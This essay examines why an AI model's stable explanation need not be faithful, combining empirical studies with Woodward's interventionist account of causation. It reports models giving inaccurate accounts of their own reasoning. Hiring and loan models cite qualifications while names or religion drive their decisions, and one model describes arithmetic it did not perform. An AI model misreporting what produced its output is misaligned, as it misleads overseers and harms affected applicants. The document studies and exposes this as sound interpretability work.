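# When stable explanations fail to be faithful accounts of a model's reasoning

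## Stable explanations and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation of an AI model's output faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and stable if it stays the same when someone rewords the question. Stability is much easier to check, since it only takes rewording the question a few times and comparing the explanations. People who evaluate AI systems therefore often treat a stable explanation as probably faithful.

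A study of job screening shows how a model's explanation can be stable without being faithful. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, decide which applicants for information technology jobs should get an interview. The models saw each CV in versions that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions meant to keep race and gender out of the decision, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. Once the prompts included realistic details, such as the employer's description of its own culture, the models favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, with interview rates up to 12 percentage points apart. Where the gap was statistically significant, Karvonen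 and Marks searched the models' justifications by keyword and also had the OpenAI model GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. The models attributed their decisions to qualifications under all four instructions, although the instructions were not exact paraphrases of one another.

In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 read the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both replies list about twenty years of experience, a degree in electrical engineering, a military background and a CV that could look more polished. Only Williams got the interview. A single pair proves little, because a model may change its answer on a second run even with the same name. The evidence that names mattered is the gap over the whole set, which was 10 to 11 points for this model.

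### Kinds of explanation

The screening models' written accounts are one kind of explanation. Another is a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each of the $n$ words or word-pieces in a text. One way to get these numbers is to delete each piece in turn and measure how much the output changes.

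A *self-explanation* is a language model's statement of why it gave an answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Developers adopted chain of thought largely because it improves performance on hard problems, but many people now interpret it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% of them rely on that interpretation for a method or a safety argument.

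A *circuit* is a part of a neural network said to carry out a given behaviour. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the search for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge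 will act on it. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's answer is right. Wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones, so Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct answers to judge faithfulness. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how much an explanation helps its users. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, since they would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, but no highlight would reflect what the model had done.

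Barez and colleagues recount how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation of 36 + 59. They found that the model drew partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation is plausible because schools teach that method, but it leaves out the lookup. Conversely, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can answer wrongly and explain faithfully how it went wrong.

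"How the model actually reasoned" is a loose phrase, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves later found the requirement vague. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they redefined it as accurately attributing causality to the model. Barez and colleagues also define it causally, with four requirements. The stated reasons must affect the answer, so that replacing one with its negation should change the result. The answer must depend on those reasons and not on an ulterior factor. The account must disclose every critical cause. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. This last requirement fits badly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful account must then report the incorrect reasoning.

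Without it, the definition comes to this: a faithful explanation correctly says what produced the model's output, so that changing what it cites changes the output as it implies. To read an explanation as a set of claims about what would happen under changes is an idea that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from the philosopher James Woodward. (In causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from statistical data, "faithfulness" means something else: the assumption that the data show no independence between variables beyond those the graph implies.)

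The *claimed cause* is the factor given in an explanation as the reason for the output. An *unmentioned cause* is a factor that influenced the output but is missing from the explanation. In the screening study, the candidate's record is the claimed cause and the name is an unmentioned cause.

An explanation can mislead even when the cause it cites did affect the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications that differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, describing the same ratio as a weakness that creditworthiness outweighs. The ratio may well have counted in both decisions, but it can't explain why they differed, because it was the same in both applications. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved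 applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision flipped.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and they ask for a graded measure. By such a measure, self-explanations can be quite useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict what a model would do, with and without its explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The paper also describes a driving dilemma in which a model's explanation implied one choice, but the model made the other once the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders.

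Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tried to score these properties separately, using six models and 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. To test faithfulness, they removed from the question each clinical concept that a model had cited and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. On average, 21% of the concepts cited for a right answer made a difference, compared with 40% for a wrong answer. The higher score for wrong answers need not mean that their explanations are more faithful, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch after almost any edit, and models are more often unsure when they are wrong. The test can also miss real causes. If two findings each suffice for a diagnosis, removing either one changes nothing. The comparison does show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasons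 given for it pass the test.

### What counts as staying the same

A *meaning-preserving intervention* is a change to the input or question that leaves its content the same. A *stable explanation* is one whose content stays the same under such changes. One paraphrase used by Bolla and colleagues gave a newborn's weight as 7 lb 10 oz instead of 3466 grams. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and then name the attribute that had mattered most. They changed only the order, shuffling the attributes and swapping which option came first.

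They also fitted a statistical model to each LLM's earlier choices to infer which attribute was driving them. The attribute the LLM named matched the inferred one 61% of the time, and this partial mismatch persisted when the order changed. The figure probably understates the match, because the statistical model predicted the LLM's choice correctly only 80% of the time. When it predicted the wrong option, the attribute it inferred was one that favoured the option the LLM had rejected.

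It is hard to measure whether two explanations have the same content. Bolla and colleagues put each question to each model ten times without rewording it. GPT-4o-mini's reasoning texts were very alike, with a similarity score of 0.89, where 1 means identical. The lists of key clinical factors from the same runs overlapped by only about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text similarity can be high merely because two texts discuss the same patient in the same style, and the overlap between lists can be low because "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" may count as different concepts, so neither measure shows whether the model gave the same explanation twice.

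It is also not always clear whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning. The newborn in the example above had an unusually small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart, and GPT-4o-mini's answer pointed to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. One paraphrase replaced the jaw and palate defects with "distinct facial features", and the model switched to a different chromosomal disorder. Bolla and colleagues count the two versions as clinically identical, but a doctor might not, because the paraphrase no longer mentions the specific jaw and palate defects. If the model's explanation had changed along with its answer, that change could have been faithful.

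### Why stability looks like a sign of faithfulness

The informal case for trusting stable explanations starts from how people judge one another. Someone who suspects that a story is invented asks about it in several ways to see whether the details change. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) appeals to a similar expectation, that people look for the same logic in similar situations and find a model hard to trust if its explanation changes drastically between nearly identical inputs. Taken alone, this argument is about plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces people.

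A better argument is that if the wording doesn't affect how the model reaches its answer, an explanation that changes with the wording must depend on something other than the reasoning. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies this test to models' reports about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain". The reports changed when a situation was framed differently, even though the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same, which counts against the reports' faithfulness.

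There is also a practical motive. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied LLMs that act as judges, comparing two summaries of a document and justifying the verdict. Verifying directly that a justification is faithful would mean controlling everything in the texts that might have swayed the judge, which they consider intractable. So they hold the texts fixed, vary labels that ought not to matter (who or what wrote each summary, or an empty badge of quality), and watch whether anything moves. Write $X$ for the texts, $C$ for the labels, $r$ for the verdict and $\phi(e)$ for some measurable property of the explanation $e$. A judge passes if

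$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X].$$

The two equations mean that the labels affect neither the verdict nor the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues call this a practical surrogate for faithfulness. Testing for it catches real failures, including many in their own judges, whose justifications shifted towards whichever label was shown. But neither equation has a term for what in the texts led the judge to its verdict.

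### The assumption behind the inference

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests then in use, which they report without endorsing. The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Tests that delete highly scored words depend on this assumption. The *prediction assumption*, the one relevant to stability, is that, given similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if it reasons similarly.

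Suppose a model gives the same answer and the same explanation for a question and a paraphrase of it. The argument that the explanation is faithful then goes as follows.

1. The two questions are similar.
2. The two answers are similar.
3. So the model reasoned similarly both times.
4. The two explanations are similar.
5. So the explanation correctly describes the reasoning.

An observer can check steps 1, 2 and 4 by reading. Step 3 is about something nobody has observed, and it depends entirely on one direction of the prediction assumption, that similar decisions imply similar reasoning.

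That direction is open to doubt. A model can compute 36 + 59 in at least two ways, and the answer doesn't show which one it used. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the notion of "similar input" is itself unreliable for language models, since removing a comma can change the output. If rewording an input can make a model reach the same answer in a different way, a faithful explanation should change too, and an explanation that stays the same is suspect.

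Suppose step 3 still holds. Then if the reasoning was the same both times and the explanations differ, at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg draw this corollary, and note that the assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Step 5 instead infers from stable reasoning and a stable explanation that the explanation describes the reasoning, but that inference is not part of the prediction assumption. If an explanation survives every rewording, is that any reason to believe that it names what produced the output, and if so, how strong a reason?

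## Invariance, stability and proportionality in causal explanation

An explanation that names what produced an output makes a causal claim, so judging it requires some account of what causes are. James Woodward's interventionist theory is one of the most influential such accounts in the philosophy of science. Woodward developed it, partly with Christopher Hitchcock, to suit sciences such as biology and economics, where laws without exceptions are rare. Its central idea is that a cause is something one could change to change the effect. Woodward also uses the term "stability", but he applies it to the relation between a cause and an effect rather than to an explanation. The relation is stable if it continues to hold when the surrounding circumstances change.

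### Interventions and the minimal condition

The theory describes causes and effects as variables, meaning anything that can take at least two values, such as the height of a plant or whether a driver is pressing the accelerator. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, defines an *intervention* on a variable $X$, with respect to another variable $Y$, as a process that changes $X$ directly and changes $Y$, if at all, only through $X$. The process must also be uncorrelated with the other causes of $Y$, apart from any on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

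Many ways of changing $X$ do not meet this definition. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagine someone watering a plant with a high-pressure hose. The plant gets more water, but if the jet also damages it, a change in its height may be due to the damage, so hosing is not an intervention on the amount of water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the paradigm of an intervention is a randomised experiment, which assigns treatment at random. But an intervention need not be something anyone could carry out, and the definition does not mention human beings.

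Woodward uses this notion to state a minimal condition for causation. $X$ causes $Y$ if and only if there are background circumstances in which some intervention changing $X$ from one value $x_1$ to another value $x_2$ would change $Y$ from $y_1$ to a different value $y_2$. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, stresses that this condition is easy to meet, because one such change in one set of circumstances is enough. For example, tickling causes laughter because it can make people laugh when they are neither furious nor comatose.

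The condition still excludes a great deal. Suppose smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, and neither affects the other. People with yellow fingers will then get lung cancer more often than other people. Persuading smokers to quit would change both their fingers and their cancer risk, but it would not be an intervention on the fingers, because it affects the risk by a separate route. An experimenter could intervene on the fingers by staining or bleaching those of randomly chosen people. This would not change the cancer rate, so yellow fingers do not cause cancer, even though they predict it.

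According to Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, a minimally adequate explanation of a single event, such as a car accelerating, has three parts: the car accelerated, the driver pressed the pedal, and pressing the pedal causes the car to accelerate. The causal claim must hold in the actual circumstances, so that this car, on this occasion, would not have accelerated if the driver had not pressed the pedal. It need not hold in other circumstances, such as when the pedal has come loose from the engine.

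### What-if questions and explanatory depth

Woodward and Hitchcock take the purpose of an explanation to be answering *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, questions about how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. In their main example, the height $Y$ of a particular plant depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertiliser $X_2$ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

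where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. This is nothing like a law of nature. It may fail for other plants, and it certainly fails for a plant under a metre of water. But if an extra amount $\Delta X_1$ of water really would have made this plant taller by about $a_1\Delta X_1$, the formula explains something about its height.

The same test separates relevant from irrelevant factors. The electric field at a distance $r$ from a long straight wire is $E = \lambda / 2\pi\varepsilon_0 r$, where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law, and they can use the same method to calculate the field if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. Repainting the wire would not change the field, so the wire's colour is irrelevant to the explanation.

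Some explanations answer more of these questions than others, and Hitchcock and Woodward call them deeper. Galileo's law of free fall, $h = 4.9\,t^2$, relates the height in metres from which an object falls to the time in seconds that it takes. It gives the right answer for many heights, but not on Mars, and not for a drop from a height comparable to the Earth's radius. From Newton's laws one can derive, for short drops,

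$$h = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{GM}{R^2}\,t^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ and $R$ are the mass and radius of the planet. With the Earth's values, the factor in front of $t^2$ comes to about 4.9. Newton's version is deeper because it includes two variables on which the time of fall depends and which Galileo's law leaves in the background. One can use it to answer what would happen if the Earth were heavier.

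A generalisation can cover many cases without giving a deep explanation in this sense. The microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 kelvin in every region of the universe. This generalisation has enormous scope, but it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on that temperature, and Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the generalisation is not explanatory. They also compare two imaginary neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalisations about the two circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, neither gives a deeper explanation than the other, even though the first circuit is found in many more animals.

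Nor is it enough for a generalisation to be right at a number of separate points. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a distorted version of Galileo's law,

$$h + (h-h_0)(h-h_1)\cdots(h-h_n) = at^2,$$

where $a$ is the same constant as before. At each of the heights $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ the added product is zero, so the formula agrees with Galileo's law there. Between those heights it is wrong. They compare it to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day, and deny that it explains anything. To exclude such cases they suggest that a generalisation should hold for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one.

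### Varying the cause and varying the background

A causal relation can survive two kinds of change. It is *invariant* if it still holds when an intervention sets the cause to other values. Hooke's law, which relates the force a spring exerts to its extension, is invariant over moderate extensions but fails when the spring breaks. A relation is *stable* if it still holds when conditions it does not mention change. For example, smoking causes lung cancer across different diets, environments and demographic groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists give the most weight to invariance under interventions when they judge how good an explanation is.

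Blanchard and colleagues note that philosophers often call stability "invariance", and that Woodward has used "invariance" in both senses in different works. They define a state of affairs as a background circumstance, relative to the claim that $X$ causes $Y$, if no value of $X$ or $Y$ carries explicit information about whether it obtains. For example, whether the accelerator is properly connected is a background circumstance for the claim that pressing it makes the car go faster, because "pressed" and "accelerated" don't specify whether it is connected.

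Blanchard and colleagues argue that "stability" covers two different virtues. Suppose a gene makes its carriers seek out danger, and Mary, a carrier, went bungee-jumping yesterday. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping is true in her case, but it holds only for carriers who can afford the sport and live near somewhere that offers it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking holds wherever any risky activity is available, including reckless driving. This second claim is *broader* because it holds in every circumstance where the first does, and in others as well.

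The second virtue is *guidance*. High levels of low-density cholesterol are a major risk factor for heart disease, while high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" hold in the same circumstances, so neither is broader. But only the second claim specifies that the cholesterol must be low-density, so a doctor who relied on it would not mistake a patient with harmless cholesterol for one at risk.

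Breadth and guidance suit different ideas of what an explanation is for. A broad generalisation shows that the outcome would have happened even if many details had been different, whereas a guiding one identifies details that the outcome depended on. On Hitchcock and Woodward's measure, only guidance adds depth. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the lungs) by causing thrombosis (the formation of a blood clot). Smoking can cause thrombosis too, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". But we learn from the pregnancy claim what would have happened without the pregnancy, and from the thrombosis claim what would have happened without the clot. The two claims answer different what-if questions, and neither answers more of them than the other.

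It can also be hard to tell which of two claims is more stable. The comparison is easy when one claim holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some others too. When the two sets of circumstances overlap only partly or not at all, Blanchard and colleagues think there may be no way to decide, because that would require counting the circumstances and weighing their importance.

### Proportionality

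A cause can also be described in too much or too little detail. In the philosopher Stephen Yablo's standard example, a pigeon has been trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Its pecking could be explained by the target being scarlet or by the target being red. Yablo held that red is the better answer because it is *proportional* to the effect, meaning it includes enough detail to account for the pecking and no more.

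Yablo made this precise by comparing a cause with more general and more specific descriptions of it. A cause is proportional to its effect if it meets two requirements. First, the effect would not have happened if a more general description had been true without the cause. Second, the effect would still have happened if the cause had occurred without any given more specific version of it. Red meets both requirements, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a coloured target that was not red, and it would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first, because red is a more general description and the pigeon would have pecked at a target that was red without being scarlet.

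Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the scarlet answer. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, distinguishes three views. On the metaphysical view, proportionality bears on whether a causal claim is true; on the epistemic view, on how well it explains; and on the pragmatic view, on whether it is appropriate to assert in conversation. The survey attributes the epistemic view to Woodward. By the minimal condition, "scarlet causes pecking" is true, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pigeon from pecking. Its fault is leaving out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

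Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality required a causal claim to convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect takes its different values, and no other information. In particular, different values of the cause had to go with different values of the effect. This requirement was too weak because it allowed a case devised by Franklin-Hall, in which the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values match up perfectly, although the variable leaves out every other colour. The requirement was also too strong, because it ruled out a case from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If $X = 3$ and $X = 22$ both give $Y = 6$, two values of the cause go with one value of the effect, but there is nothing wrong with saying that $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$.

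In 2018 Woodward replaced the definition with a comparison between causal claims that explain the same effect using different variables and all satisfy the minimal condition. Other things being equal, the better claim more fully represents what the effect depends on, without implying dependencies that do not exist, so proportionality comes in degrees. Red is a better variable than scarlet-or-cyan because with red one can predict what the pigeon will do for every colour. This standard does not count against Shapiro and Sober's function, since the function gives the correct value of $Y$ for every value of $X$. Woodward replied to Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, where he again described proportionality as how far causal claims represent the full range of dependencies.

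A very detailed variable can do equally well by this standard. Let $s$ be the exact shade of the target, and let $p(s)$ be 1 if the pigeon pecks at that shade and 0 if it does not. A complete list of $p(s)$ for every shade leaves out nothing that the red variable covers. What makes it permissible to use red instead is a fact about the pigeon. If $R(s)$ records only whether the shade is red, then

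$$p(s) = p(s') \quad \text{whenever} \quad R(s) = R(s').$$

Once we know whether the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*. More generally, detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given some coarser variables, if both sets make a difference to the effect but changing the detailed variables while holding the coarser ones fixed does not.

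In real systems, conditional irrelevance usually holds only approximately. Almost all arrangements of a gas's molecules that are compatible with its temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour, but a few do not. Conditional irrelevance also depends on the effect being explained. We can ignore quantum mechanics when explaining how a gas's pressure changes with its temperature, but not when explaining its specific heat, the amount of energy needed to warm it.

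### Choosing a level of description

Franklin-Hall's scarlet-or-cyan variable is part of a larger objection. Scientists often explain phenomena at a moderately high level. An ecologist explains a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, without tracing each fox's path. Woodward had hoped that interventionist standards would show why such explanations are sometimes better than more detailed ones. Franklin-Hall argues that they cannot, because interventionists let almost anything count as a variable.

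Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality fails because scarlet-or-cyan satisfies it. Adding a requirement of *exhaustivity*, that the values of the cause cover every way in which the effect might come about, eliminates scarlet-or-cyan but favours variables that are too broad. Food, a tickle under the chin or an electric current in the cerebellum would also make the pigeon peck, so a variable that takes one value if any of these happens or the target is red, and another otherwise, is more exhaustive than red. By the same reasoning, the best explanation for the lack of rabbits would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. No ecologist would accept that, since it hardly narrows down what happened.

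Franklin-Hall shows that requiring stability does not exclude such combined variables. The red target causes pecking only if there is light, and food may do so only if the air carries its smell to the pigeon. The combined variable needs all these background conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But the conditions can be written into the cause, which becomes a red target in good light, or food in moving air, and so on through the whole list. No change in the background can then upset the relation, which is now as stable as a law of physics. The resulting explanation is useless, since it amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked because it was in circumstances in which it pecks.

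Woodward's reply relies on the difference between a variable and its values. A single variable cannot take two values at once, just as a cannonball cannot weigh both 10 and 20 kilograms. But an experimenter can show the pigeon a red target and tickle it at the same time, or do either without the other, so colour and tickling are separate variables. A blindfold would block the effect of the red target and leave the effect of tickling intact. A diagram with separate arrows from colour, tickling and electric current to pecking represents this, so by Woodward's revised standard it is better than a single combined variable, which does not. The reply also seems to cover the perfectly stable variable, since an experimenter can vary the light and the colour of the target independently.

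Woodward concedes more when comparing high-level explanations with more detailed ones. Franklin-Hall says that by interventionist standards an explanation in terms of fundamental physics would always be better, because it would answer more what-if questions. Woodward answers that the standards apply only to explanations that someone can produce. Nobody has derived the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, and knowing that a derivation must exist does not explain a crash. Woodward does not argue that the high-level explanation would still be better if physicists could produce the derivation. It would be no worse where conditional irrelevance holds. As *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* observes, this gives up on showing that high-level explanations are superior in themselves, and proportionality now permits coarse variables without requiring them.

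In a separate reply, Thomas Blanchard defends more of the original ambition. He argues that interventionists explain something in order to identify the interventions that would have changed it, and that moderately abstract explanations serve this goal best. Someone who wants to stop the pigeon pecking learns more from "red" than from "scarlet", which is too specific and wrongly suggests that switching to crimson might work. They also learn more from "red" than from the long list, which is too general to show which of its items was present.

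Neither reply settles every case. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems at least as good an explanation as "Socrates died because he drank some poison", although the second covers more of the ways he could have died. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses several such examples, along with the proposal that we should prefer explanations that cite "natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. Woodward has tried to keep such metaphysical assumptions out of the theory.

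### What stability cannot supply

In the dispute over levels, all the candidates are causes. Swapping the scarlet target for a cyan one would stop the pigeon from pecking, and Socrates would have lived longer without the hemlock. Stability and proportionality help to choose among claims that already satisfy the minimal condition, but they cannot replace that condition.

Woodward writes, "Mere stability under some or even many changes is not sufficient for explanatoriness", and the correlation between yellow fingers and lung cancer shows why. If people smoke less, there are fewer yellow fingers and fewer cancers, so the correlation holds. Woodward adds that background conditions like the price of tea in China don't affect it either. It breaks down only when someone changes the colour of the fingers without changing how much their owner smokes.

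Hitchcock and Woodward ask how holding under more background conditions can make a generalisation a better explanation, if holding under many of them does not make it explanatory in the first place. They answer that a generalisation that fails when the background changes has left out something on which the effect depends. One that still holds does so because it already includes the relevant variables, as Newton's laws include the mass of the planet. The additional information about what the effect depends on improves the explanation, and greater stability is a consequence of it. This answer fits guidance better than breadth, as Blanchard and colleagues' examples indicate. In Blanchard and colleagues' account, breadth is also no substitute for the minimal condition that, in the case at hand, changing the cause would have changed the effect. How widely a claim holds matters only once it meets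 that condition.

Hitchcock and Woodward therefore describe a threshold for explanation, with a continuum above it. The formula for the plant's height is just above the threshold, and a theory of plant physiology would be well above it. A well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, falls below it. Males who take the pills do not become pregnant, whatever their country or diet. But the pills do not explain why the man did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

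A relation can also be above the threshold and very unstable. Mary's gene did cause her to go bungee-jumping, even though it would not have done so if she had lived a hundred miles from the nearest bridge. So neither stability nor instability shows whether a claimed cause is actually a cause.

Establishing the minimal condition requires knowing what would happen if the cause were different. An experiment is the most direct way to find out, though Woodward does not think it is the only way, and some theorems show that invariance can be evidence of causation under further assumptions. But the evidence has to bear on changes to the claimed cause. A paraphrase that preserves a question's meaning changes the wording but not the content that an explanation cites.

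## Why an explanation can stay the same and be wrong

Let $f$ be a model, so that $f(x)$ is its output for an input $x$, such as a job application. Let $E(x)$ be the explanation of that output, and let $G$ be the set of meaning-preserving changes, such as paraphrases. The explanation is stable if

$$E(g(x)) = E(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

Faithfulness depends on what happens when the claimed cause changes. Call the claimed cause $C$, and write $x_{C=c}$ for the input after an intervention that sets $C$ to the value $c$ and leaves the other facts alone. If the explanation for a rejection is "too little experience", then $C$ is the applicant's experience, and the explanation implies that the model would have accepted the same applicant with more of it. In general, an explanation implies some output $\hat{y}(c)$ for each value $c$ that it covers, and it is faithful if

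$$f(x_{C=c}) = \hat{y}(c) \quad \text{for each of those values.}$$

Paraphrasing the application doesn't change the applicant's experience, so $C(g(x)) = C(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$. A rewording test therefore shows what the model does at only one value of $C$, but faithfulness depends on what it does at other values.

Checking that the decision also stays the same does not solve this. For any model that passes, we can imagine another that gives the same outputs for $x$ and all its paraphrases but responds differently when $C$ changes. If both models have the same explanations, they get identical results in the rewording test, but the explanation is faithful to at most one of them.

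### A screening model that uses postcodes

Suppose a model screens 100 job applicants and rejects 40 of them solely because of their postcodes. It explains every rejection as "too little experience". All 40 rejected applicants happen to have little experience, and all 60 accepted applicants have a lot. A second model that decides by experience alone would reject the same 40 people and give the same reason.

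An auditor rewords each of the 40 rejected applications in ten ways, then changes one fact at a time in the originals.

| What the auditor changes | Model that decides by postcode | Model that decides by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Same decision and reason in 400 of 400 cases | Same decision and reason in 400 of 400 cases |
| Experience only | 0 of 40 decisions change | 40 of 40 decisions change |
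| Postcode only | 40 of 40 decisions change | 0 of 40 decisions change |

The rewordings don't distinguish between the models, and another ten thousand wouldn't either, because no applicant's experience would differ in any of them.

The false explanation also passes a check that looks more demanding. Someone who believed it would predict that the model rejects applicants with little experience and accepts the rest, and would be right about all 100. The prediction works only because experience and postcode are correlated in this pool. A single accepted applicant with little experience would have cast doubt on the explanation. The error shows only when experience varies independently of postcode, either because the auditor changes it or because the pool already includes such cases.

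*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a real case of this kind. In a driving dilemma, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to act against its own explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. Paraphrases that kept the genders the same could not have revealed the problem.

### What rewording does test

Rewording an application tests whether its wording matters. If the model accepts a rejected applicant after a paraphrase, something other than experience made a difference, which shows that an explanation citing only experience is incomplete. In the postcode example, the test correctly shows that phrasing was not why the model rejected the applications.

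A paraphrase leaves the claimed cause alone unless the explanation cites particular words and the paraphrase replaces them. If a feature attribution gives the word "tedious" the highest score in a film review, replacing it with "boring" changes the claimed cause while roughly preserving the meaning. But this tests only whether the model depended on that exact word. Testing whether it was responding to the criticism would require replacing "tedious" with something like "gripping", which changes what the review says.

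Feature attributions based on deleting words can be evidence about what the model depends on. The deletions provide that evidence whether or not anyone compares the explanation with the one for a paraphrase.

### A stable relation and a stable report

The word "stability" makes the inference from a stable explanation to a faithful one look better than it is. In Woodward's theory, stability is a property of causal relations, but a rewording test checks whether a report about a cause stays the same.

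The difference is clear if we treat wording as a background condition. Write $f(c, b)$ for the model's decision about an applicant with experience $c$ whose application has wording $b$, with everything else fixed. For the relation between experience and the decision to be stable, there must be some other level of experience $c'$ such that

$$f(c', b) \neq f(c, b) \quad \text{for every wording } b \text{ in the range tested.}$$

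For the report to be stable, it is enough that

$$E(c, b) = E(c, b') \quad \text{for any two wordings } b \text{ and } b'.$$

To test the relation, an auditor has to change the experience within each wording of the application. Rewording alone is only half of the test, because it changes the background and leaves the cause the same.

The postcode example has both kinds of stability, but they concern different factors. The relation between postcode and rejection is stable, since a different postcode would reverse the decision in all ten wordings. The model's stated reason, inexperience, is equally stable. An auditor who sees the same decisions and reasons every time may conclude that the model consistently rejects people for inexperience, when it is consistently using their postcodes.

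Hitchcock and Woodward value stability in causal generalisations, which may remain stable because they include the variables that matter. That reason doesn't carry over to reports, because a report can stay the same simply because the input has no effect on what the explainer produces.

### Explanations that never change

The limiting case is an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, discuss a common way to measure instability, which takes the largest value of

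$$\frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert x - x_j \rVert}$$

over the data points $x_j$ close to $x$. The ratio compares the distance between two explanations with the distance between the inputs they explain. If the explanation is always the same, the numerator is always zero. Such an explainer would therefore achieve perfect stability, "no matter how wrong it is".

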